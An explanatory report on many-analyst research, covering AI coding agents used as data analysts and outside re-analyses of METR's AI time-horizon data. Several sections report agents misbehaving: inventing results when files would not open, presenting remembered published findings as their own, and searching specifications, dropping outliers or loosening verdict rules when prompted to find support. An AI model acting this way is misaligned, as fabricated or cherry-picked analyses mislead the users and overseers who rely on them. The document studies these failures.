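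In the DACA study, unlike in most many-analyst studies, the organisers could count some of the analysts' mistakes. Nobody knew the true effect of the programme, but the stage 2 instructions defined the eligible group, so the organisers could read each team's code and check whether it had defined the group correctly.

One eligibility rule required people to have finished high school or be military veterans. In the survey data, code 1 stands for non-veterans and code 2 for veterans. Four teams selected code 1 for this rule, probably because they misread the documentation. Since most people are not veterans, this nearly cancelled the education requirement. A published paper would probably have described the rule correctly, and a reader without the analysis code could not have found the mistake.

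Some mismatches had other causes. In an earlier version of the work, the organisers relied on the teams' own descriptions of their samples and found deviations from the instructions at similar rates. Some teams must therefore have misunderstood or overlooked a rule, or decided not to follow it. Statistical skill may do little to prevent this, which could be one reason experienced analysts did not agree more.

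### What each cause implies about the remedy

Where the question is ambiguous, organisers can state the estimand before anyone starts work. For the soccer study, they would specify whether the target is the raw difference in red cards or the difference between players who are alike in every other relevant respect. The DACA study shows that organisers also need to check that teams have applied the written instructions. One way is to compare the teams' sample sizes before looking at any results. If organisers leave a question vague on purpose, they can sort the answers by estimand afterwards.

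Analysts prepare data differently, and papers often describe this stage only briefly, so more openness about it is needed. Huntington-Klein and Portner note that the files researchers publish with their papers often start from already cleaned data, and they recommend that journals also require the cleaning code. Giving every team the same cleaned dataset reduces disagreement more directly, but any mistake in that dataset then affects every result. A safer design would have two or more groups prepare the data independently and resolve their differences before the main analysis.

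If beliefs influence modelling choices, preregistration offers limited protection, because analysts can register the plan that suits their views. Organisers can record beliefs beforehand and recruit enough people on each side for a meaningful comparison, which the immigration study did not manage. Borjas and Breznau also suggest tracking every step of an analysis, including the models researchers discard. Such a record could show whether researchers stop searching once they find a result they like.

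The evidence on skill gives little reason to expect that more senior analysts would agree more closely. Mistakes need a different remedy, such as having a second person check the code against the written plan. Organisers can also include a question with a known answer to see how often teams get it wrong.

Analysts also disagree because they use different rules to turn their estimates into a verdict. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that in the immigration study, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. A common estimand and clean data would not fix this, so organisers would have to set the rule in advance. For example, they could count a hypothesis as supported only if at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant.

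## AI agents used as independent analysts

An AI agent, here a language model that writes and runs code over many steps, can take the analyst's place in a many-analyst study. Agents are fast and cheap. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) puts one complete analysis at about 15 minutes and $1.68. Agents also allow a new kind of experiment, in which an organiser writes a belief into an agent's instructions, changes nothing else and compares the results. Nobody could assign beliefs to the human researchers in the immigration study.

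### How an AI many-analyst study runs

Martin Bertran, Riccardo Fogliato and Steven Wu used this design in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis in plain language and a fixed estimand (the quantity to estimate). It then worked alone for up to an hour, cleaning the data, choosing control variables and a statistical model, and running its own code. Its final report had to include an estimate, a 95% interval, a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect) and a verdict of "supported" or "not supported". Inconclusive evidence counted as "not supported".

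An AI auditor then read the whole transcript, including the code and its output, scored the analysis on 13 criteria and judged whether it was valid. This step was needed because, in pilot runs, some agents that couldn't open the data files due to a software fault still submitted confident reports with invented results.

Bertran and colleagues used three datasets: the soccer data from the 29-team study, a long-running American election survey, and data from a randomised trial of AI help for programmers. The agents used the election survey to test whether people who watch more national television news hold policy positions that fit their stated ideology more closely. Four models from 2025 served as analysts (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3), each under five sets of instructions, or personas.

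| Persona | What the instructions told the agent | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false, so expect to disconfirm it | 21% |
| Neutral | Be rigorous and transparent | 23% |
| Favourable | Expect the data to confirm the hypothesis, but keep to sound practice | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
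| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Maximise the support by any means, and keep quiet about the exercise | 57% |

Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed the audit. The auditor rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs, so it caught much of the worst behaviour. The rejected confirmation-seeking runs had more often searched through many specifications or restricted the sample in ways that changed the result. Many of the Qwen runs failed for reasons unrelated to steering, either leaving the report unfinished or analysing the wrong variable.

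Even among the runs that passed the audit, the share supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points between the sceptical and the strongly confirmation-seeking persona on the television question, and by 66 points on the programming trial. These gaps show how far a determined user could shift the results and still pass an audit. A careful user would probably see much smaller shifts, because the comparison is between a hostile analyst and one told to find support.

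The agents reached their results through different analytic choices. With the election survey, sceptical agents usually applied the survey weights, which correct for how respondents were selected and tend to widen the interval, while strongly confirmation-seeking agents preferred simpler models without weights. With the soccer data, sceptical agents often accounted for the same player appearing many times, which also makes a significant result harder to reach. Each of these choices can look like ordinary practice in a published paper.

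### METR's trial of AI help for programmers

The programming trial makes this a direct many-analyst test of a question about AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to save time.

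METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most.

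METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than its 2025 estimates suggest, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* goes a little further and says the new data suggest a material acceleration. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. One of its estimates, a 20% speedup, deliberately uses values that lean high to show how much selection could matter.

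Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the data from the first trial and asked whether AI assistance made tasks take longer. The quantity to estimate was the ratio of typical time with AI to typical time without it, comparing tasks done by the same developer. The trial was recent enough that its result was probably not in the models' training data.

Under neutral instructions, the evidence for a slowdown was weaker than under either confirmation-seeking persona, with higher p-values and less frequent support. Bertran and colleagues chart the neutral support rate but do not give the figure. The strongly confirmation-seeking runs supported a slowdown 66 percentage points more often than the sceptical runs, so their support rate must have been at least 66% and the sceptical rate at most 34%.

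The extremes differed mainly in how they treated outliers. Strongly confirmation-seeking agents removed unusual task times much more often, which can increase the estimated slowdown. The verdict was probably easy to change because METR's own interval began at only 2%, so it would have included zero if the estimate had been slightly smaller or the interval slightly wider.

The claim that AI slowed these developers in early 2025 therefore depends a good deal on who analyses the data. More analyses of the 2025 data could not show whether AI slows developers now.

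### Disagreement without steering

Agents also disagree when nobody steers them. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models from three companies a routine task with twelve years of government appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to work out who had been reappointed and then test whether the reappointment rate was related to the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander ran the task 480 times, ten times for each combination of model, prompt style and randomness setting.

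Identical settings often gave different results, even with the randomness setting at zero. The estimates fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander attribute mostly to data preparation, such as how the code sorted records and handled missing names. The slopes varied in size and sign. Most attempts found no significant relationship, in line with a human analysis, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion. The models in this study had to write their code in one go. Agents that can inspect their results and correct errors might differ less, though those run by Bertran and colleagues still differed.

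### Two coding agents and the immigration data

Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the immigration study with two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Like the human teams, the agents had to choose their own estimand and design their own test of whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent completed 20 runs under a neutral prompt.

The estimates from Codex and Claude Code were broadly similar to those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. In all three groups, the most common result was an interval that included zero, which accounted for 59% of the human estimates, 61% of Codex's and 77% of Claude Code's. However, Claude Code produced far fewer significantly positive estimates than the human teams (4% against 19%). Both agents also differed from the human teams when they combined several survey questions into one score.

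Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the runs with two other prompts. In one, they told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. In the other, they told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
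| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to select support | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief hardly changed either agent's average estimate, and the small changes in verdicts could easily be chance. The instruction to select support raised Claude Code's share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. Its estimates changed much less. The share that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, a difference within the margin of error. Codex's estimates and verdicts barely changed.

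Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to plans that lacked a rule for reaching a verdict. Claude Code stated such a rule in 11 of 20 plans under the neutral prompt and in 8 of 20 under the instruction to select support. At least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule under that instruction ended in support.

The drop from 11 rules to 8 is too small to explain the whole reversal. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule ended in support, but at least 6 of the 8 steered runs with one did. Some of those rules were easier to satisfy, and three steered runs loosened their criteria. Agents seem to have stopped using others by the end, since the number of conclusions that quoted a rule fell from 10 to 2. Asking an agent to write down a rule in advance is therefore weak protection. An organiser who wants the rule to hold should apply it to the estimates instead of leaving that to the agent.

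### Whether bias enters through estimates or verdicts

The two papers seem to disagree about where steering takes effect. Alizadeh and colleagues found that it affected almost only the verdict, while Bertran and colleagues found that it also changed the statistical results behind the verdict. Much of this difference may come from what they measured.

Alizadeh and colleagues analyzed every estimate an agent produced, an average of 53 per run for Claude Code, while Bertran and colleagues analyzed only the estimate each agent presented as its main result. Suppose an agent runs 50 models and finds 10 that support the hypothesis. Reporting one of those 10 as its main result changes the main result but not the distribution of all 50. An agent that is biased only in which estimate it reports would therefore look unbiased by the first measure and biased by the second.

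The audit may also have hidden some of the bias in verdicts. One of its 13 criteria was whether the verdict followed from the size and uncertainty of the estimate, so runs that declared support based on weak estimates were more likely to fail. Excluding those runs would leave mostly runs whose estimates had shifted along with their verdicts. Alizadeh and colleagues excluded no runs.

A p-value can also change while the estimate stays the same, because it depends on the standard error too. The soccer agents' treatment of repeated players is an example. In such cases bias enters through the stated uncertainty, and comparing only the estimates would not reveal it.

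Studies disagree more sharply about how much a belief affects an agent's estimates when the agent isn't told to favour it. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including the immigration question, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent ran 10 rounds of 10 models and then chose one of the 100 as its final result. On immigration, the average estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human researchers with opposing views. Alizadeh and colleagues had found almost no effect of belief on estimates from the same survey programme.

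In the logs from Miao and colleagues, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, and the gap between them grew as they saw more of their own output. For example, two agents found similar small negative estimates in their simplest models. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated them as evidence for the hypothesis, while the one with the pro-immigration belief attributed them to other differences between countries and added controls. The gap widened further when the agents chose their final models. A smaller gap, of 0.008, appeared even after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real link to people's attitudes.

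Several differences in design could explain the conflict. Alizadeh and colleagues compared an anti-immigration prompt with a neutral one, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, which should give a larger gap. Miao and colleagues also made their agents search in rounds and pick a single winner, which gives a belief more chances to affect the result. The product is a less likely explanation, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Codex, and they also found them when the estimand was fixed. Researchers could test these explanations by running opposite beliefs through both procedures and recording every estimate, the chosen estimate and the verdict each time.

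For now, the safest reading is that an explicit instruction to find support can substantially change some agents' verdicts, and that the effect of a belief alone depends on how the agent searches. An organiser who checks only the estimates or only the verdicts may miss these effects.

Miao and colleagues suggest a way to detect selective reporting. They use agents to generate many plausible analyses and then calculate an m-value, the probability that an analysis from this collection would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. If researchers picked analyses at random from the collection, about 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05. In the immigration study with human analysts, 13.5% did. This suggests some selective reporting, or human methods that the agents rarely use. The m-value also depends on which analyses the agents generate, and they may leave out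 reasonable choices.

### Choices that checklists miss

To explain why analyses differ, researchers usually sort analysts' decisions into a fixed list of categories, such as the type of model or the set of controls. Arjun Balaji, Batuhan Duru Yeltekin and Tian Zheng argue in *ForkSCOPE* (September 2026) that these lists leave out many choices analysts make. Their tool, also called ForkSCOPE, starts without a list. Language models extract each decision from the analysis code, group decisions that do the same thing and then identify which are alternatives to one another. A person reviews the unclear cases.

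Bertran and colleagues had sorted 1,120 decisions from the soccer runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* into a fixed codebook, and 33% fitted none of its categories. Balaji and colleagues analysed 204 of these runs together with code from 19 of the original human teams, and found 317 points at which analyses took different routes. Of the points that analysts reached most often, 60% had no counterpart in the codebook. For example, the codebook omitted the search through alternative models that some agents carried out but didn't include in their submitted code. Readers need to know about that search to interpret a p-value.

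Only 17 of the 317 decision points were both common and seriously contested. Of these, the choice of how to calculate standard errors was most closely tied to the agents' verdicts. This fits the earlier evidence that steering can change verdicts by changing the uncertainty agents report. In runs left out of the fitting, the choices accounted for about 29% of the variation in verdicts but only 8% of the variation in (log) odds ratios, which measure the size of the effect. The choices were not randomly assigned, so these are correlations.

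The total of 317 decision points is uncertain. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the last stage of grouping on identical input, the count ranged from about 281 to 317. Two independent builds produced the same common decision points, and most of the instability was among rare ones. The method has also been tried only once, on one question, and all but 19 of the analyses came from one model.

A written report leaves out many of these decisions. Balaji and colleagues recovered about 64% of the coded decisions from the agents' reports and 53% from the human teams' reports. Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 results from a 2014 paper by Brady and Finnigan on the immigration hypothesis. Given only a description of the methods, the agents matched the sign and significance of 69% and 78% of the results, but almost none of the exact numbers. Given the original code,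 they reproduced every number, apart from one inconsistency in the published table. Most of the details missing from the description concerned data preparation, which is also a major source of disagreement among human teams.

Detailed instructions can narrow the spread of estimates. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one team of human analysts in the soccer study and let them depart from it, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. The remaining differences came from choices that the team's report had not mentioned.

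### Shared training, recalled answers and AI auditors

Runs of one model are not independent analysts, because they can all share its mistakes. Different models also share some tendencies, since their developers train them on much of the same text. Alizadeh and colleagues measured how similar any two analyses were on a scale from 0 (no choices in common) to 1 (identical choices). The typical score was 0.70 for two Codex analyses and about 0.45 for two by human teams. A Claude Code analysis and a Codex analysis typically scored 0.55, so analyses by agents from rival companies were more alike than those by different human teams. Both agents seldom included Eastern Europe, whereas a quarter of the human teams did.

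Agents may also remember the published answer. In the pilot runs on the soccer data, some agents stated the qualitative conclusion before looking at the data, and some reported the original study's results as their own. An auditor that reads the full transcript can catch an agent that runs no analysis, but it is less likely to notice one that keeps trying models until the result looks familiar. The agents in the immigration runs could search the web, so their estimates may be close to the human ones partly because of what they found or remembered. They seem unlikely to have copied whole methods, because no agent's model matched any human model on all 174 recorded decisions. METR's trial was a better test in this respect, but its result is now well known, and newer models may have learned it.

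Another problem is that the auditors are models too, and may be lenient towards work that resembles their own. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 both as the auditor and as one of their four analysts. Sonnet's analyses failed the audit least often, at 18%, compared with 48% for the weakest model, though Sonnet may simply have been the best analyst. Two of the researchers checked a sample of runs by hand and found no major disagreement with the auditor.

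Miao and colleagues compared AI and human reviewers more formally. Their AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 analyses (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics also reviewed 40 of the analyses, three people for each, and the majority passed 31 (78%). The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40, a modest result because a reviewer that passed every analysis would have agreed on 31. The human reviewers did not agree closely with one another, so their majority is an uncertain standard. All the reviewers worked from summaries of the methods, which would not reveal a mistake in the code.

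Some evidence from a related task suggests that people should stay involved. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had teams assess whether published social science was reproducible. Teams of people with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI.

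## Independent re-analyses of METR's data on AI capability

Besides its trial of AI help for programmers, METR maintains a widely cited chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It publishes the code and much of the data behind the chart, and several outsiders have re-analysed them. Nobody organised this work as a many-analyst study, but it allows a similar comparison. The analysts agree closely on how fast AI models have been improving, less on how capable a given model is, and least on when models will reach a level of capability far above today's.

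### How METR computes a time horizon

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. It measures how hard the task is, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

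Most of the re-analyses are based on a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest a little under 30 hours. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

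Each AI model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the model's estimated chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR estimates h and β separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 makes (t/h)^β equal to 1/4, which gives

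80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Two AI models with the same 50% horizon of 12 hours can therefore look quite different at 80%:

| Slope β | 80% horizon | Chance of success on a 1-hour task | Chance of success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 82% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 2.6 hours | 90% | 22% |

A model can consistently succeed on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

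METR plots the horizons of leading AI models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the time it takes for the horizon to double. In March 2025 METR estimated this doubling time at about seven months. With newer AI models and more tasks, the estimate had fallen to about four months by early 2026.

### METR's own test of its choices

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. In a note for METR that month, the statistician Alexander Barry examined how much other choices mattered by fitting eleven alternative curves. Some allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks, and some assume no particular formula.

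Barry concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Estimates of its capability varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Estimates for other models generally varied less. Opus 4.6 did so well that few tasks were hard enough to show where it begins to fail, so its estimates depended more on the assumed shape of the curve.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
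|---|---|
| METR's standard curve, all tasks | 12 hours |
| Alternative curves | About 8 to 12 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| METR's 95% interval | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. METR has made about 15% of the tasks public, and leaving these out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Almost all of the drop came from the model's high scores on a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry suspects that the drop reflects how far a few tasks can move the result. METR calculates its interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts, so the interval accounts for this source of uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its limits as 5.3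 and 66 hours. Most of Barry's alternatives give results inside the interval, but this is a weak test because the upper limit is about twelve times the lower one.

Better performance can even lower a model's estimated 50% time horizon. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but Opus 4.6 occasionally failed them. Those failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

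Barry was least sure about the human times. He estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about three times the true length of a task, and 80% of expert estimates within four times. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To adjust for this, he added artificial errors to the times, observed how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave the 7 hours 38 minutes in the table, but he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

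### Growth curves that fit equally well

The most detailed outside challenge came from Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. He used item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty, with AI models as the test-takers and METR's tasks as the questions. His version was Bayesian, meaning it combines the data with starting assumptions to produce a probability for each possible value. It also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

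Assuming steady exponential growth, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. This is close to METR's figure despite the different method. He then fitted three other growth curves. Two accelerate, so each doubling tends to take less time than the last, and one levels off. All four fitted the past data about equally well but predicted very different futures. The table gives the average predicted date for each threshold, with 95% intervals, at 50% success. Moss uses 125 years as a possible threshold for AI that can automate coding.

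| Growth shape | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law (accelerating) | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
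| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

METR had reported that an exponential trend fits much better than the alternatives it tried, but those alternatives were different from Moss's. Using AI models from 2019 to March 2025, METR compared exponential growth with a straight line, which adds the same number of minutes each year, and with a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. Both are easier to rule out than a curve that bends slightly. Thomas Kwa of METR objected in the comments that Moss had left out the oldest AI models, which some of Moss's curves would probably fit badly. Moss added them, and the four shapes still scored about the same, although no single smooth curve fit the faster growth since about 2024 well.

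Kwa and Moss disagree less about the future than their exchange might suggest. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI with fully general human abilities could have an unlimited time horizon. He also observed that in one prominent forecasting model, changing the assumption about how much easier each successive doubling becomes can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050. Existing data provide little evidence for choosing among these assumptions.

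### The dispute over the 80% horizon

Moss also argued that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold because it reports what he calls the typical horizon. This is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. Someone handing over a random task needs the marginal horizon, the length at which the model has an 80% chance of succeeding on such a task. The marginal horizon is shorter because a model that already succeeds 80% of the time has little room to improve, so unusually hard tasks lower its success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. At 50% the two effects cancel.

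Kwa replied that METR's figure is closer to the marginal horizon, because METR fits its curve to attempts on all the tasks at each length. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to call the figure typical but doubted that it was marginal. Barry agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right target, but Barry's Bayesian analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models, while Moss's were far shorter.

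Barry suspected the difference came from tasks for which the human time was only an expert's estimate. If an expert guesses one hour for a task that really takes five, the task will look surprisingly hard for its length. Moss included such tasks when he measured how much difficulty varies, and more variation means a shorter marginal horizon. Barry calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed. That avoids the guesses but leaves little data on long tasks, because people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest.

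Gabor Gulyas approached the same data in another way. Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, used isotonic regression, which assumes only that success does not rise as tasks get longer. His result adds a fourth estimate for what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Moss, marginal | About 5 minutes |
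| METR | 42 minutes |
| Gulyas | 1.5 hours |
| Moss, typical | About 110 minutes |

The longest horizon estimate is about 22 times the shortest. Much of that gap comes from the difference between typical and marginal horizons, and that part would remain even if every analyst used the same curve. The rest depends heavily on how analysts handle guessed task lengths, and better statistics cannot fully replace timing more people on long tasks.

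### Other outside re-fits

Gulyas's estimates of how quickly the time horizon doubles are much closer to METR's than his estimate of the 80% horizon itself is. For 18 AI models released between March 2023 and December 2025, METR's type of curve gave a doubling time of 121 days at both 50% and 80% success. Isotonic regression gave 130 days at 50% and 111 days at 80%.

METR's method and Moss's both assume that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with each doubling of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by letting the data determine the relationship across 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty barely changed between about 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. An AI model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves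 predicted held-out tasks better than METR's did, and put the horizons of some GPT-4-era models outside METR's original 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. They also estimated each AI model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks even where its minutes are slightly off. But they warn that the relationship between ability and horizon could become unusually flat or steep for tasks longer than a day. The horizon could then grow faster or slower even if AI kept improving at the same pace.

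*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take people through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

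ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and recent AI models, whose horizons depend on them, look less capable than they are. The true doubling time would then be shorter than METR's chart implies. Kwa reported a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that because most long tasks have only estimated human times, a consistent error in the estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

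Analysts agree on the doubling time only when they measure the same thing. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI model is still more reliable than METR's human participants, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 7 months for METR's over the same period, and an accelerating curve fitted it better than an exponential one. The measure becomes extremely unstable when the AI and human success curves are nearly parallel, because a tiny change in slope then moves their crossing point enormously. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, but it fell to 35.9 minutes under the assumption that well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

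### How independent the analysts were

These re-analyses are weaker evidence than the same number of independent analyses would be. The analysts selected themselves, and people who re-fit METR's curve and get the same answer may have less reason to publish. The analysts also read one another's work. Moss revised his analysis after Kwa's comments. Barry's note included a curve that an outside analyst had already applied to METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian used one of Barry's curves as their baseline, cited Moss and thanked Barry for discussions. In a planned many-analyst study, the organisers would have collected every analyst's first answer before the analysts saw one another's work.

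The re-analyses also used nearly the same data. If METR's tasks suit AI models unusually well, every re-analysis has the same problem. The agreement on doubling time still supports METR's statistics, since several of these analysts were looking for faults and used quite different methods. But it provides little evidence about work unlike METR's tasks.

### The trend in late 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put METR's current doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR had warned since May that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public AI models now reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Growth from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, but this estimate is rougher than a fitted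 trend because it uses only two endpoints, which come from different sets of tasks.

The new estimate is just below the bottom of Moss's interval. Growth could be accelerating, or the difference could come from the new tasks and AI models. There is no sign of the slowdown that some expected. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier outside reading of METR's data, estimated growth at about ten times a year, equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

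Other measures also show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easier to train AI models on them. Progress may have sped up less, or not at all, in fields where answers are harder to check.

### Errors in level and errors in shape

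For long-range forecasts, a mistake about today's horizon matters less than it seems. Under exponential growth with doubling time d, overstating every horizon by a factor of k makes the predicted date for any threshold too early by

shift in date = d × log₂(k)

A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, so at 4.3 months per doubling it shifts the date by about 14 months. The 1.5-fold spread among Barry's curves shifts it by 2.5 months. These shifts are the same whether the threshold is a week or a century.

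The effect of an error in the growth rate grows with the number of doublings. The two ends of Moss's interval for the doubling time (3.7 and 5.1 months) give dates 14 months apart after ten doublings and 28 months apart after twenty. The choice of growth curve also matters more for distant thresholds. Moss's exponential and quadratic curves give dates 10 months apart for a one-month time horizon but 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. For the one-month threshold, a tenfold error in the level of the time horizon would therefore shift the date more than the choice between those two curves.

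In his dispute with METR, Moss estimated that using the marginal 80% horizon instead of the typical one changes dates by no more than about a year. In his own results, the delay is 10 to 14 months for the accelerating curves but 20 months for the exponential one. This is because the gap between the two definitions is more than tenfold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated a typical horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes.

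Forecasts of AI capability depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. In METR's early forecast, Kwa wrote that the long-run trend, with a doubling every six to seven months, predicted a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. If the horizon is instead 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027. If the true horizon were only a tenth of METR's figure, it would reach 167 hours 12 months later, in about September 2028, which is still before 2030.

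The level matters much more for decisions about how to use AI now. A tenfold error is the difference between a model that can complete ten-hour tasks half the time and one that can complete only one-hour tasks at that rate.

A gap in level also shifts dates by a fixed amount only if the gap stays the same size. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing. He compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from AI companies' internal work, and found the extrapolations 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay dates by about 18 months at the current doubling time. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If that continued, the delay would keep growing.

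METR would expect some gap in level. It describes its tasks as cleaner than most real work and has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The evidence for different growth rates is more limited. It covers four months at one company, and Naam's METR figures were converted from Epoch AI's broader capability index, not measured directly. Outside analysts could test his claim better if AI companies released the results of individual tasks from their internal work, as METR does for its own tests.

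## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

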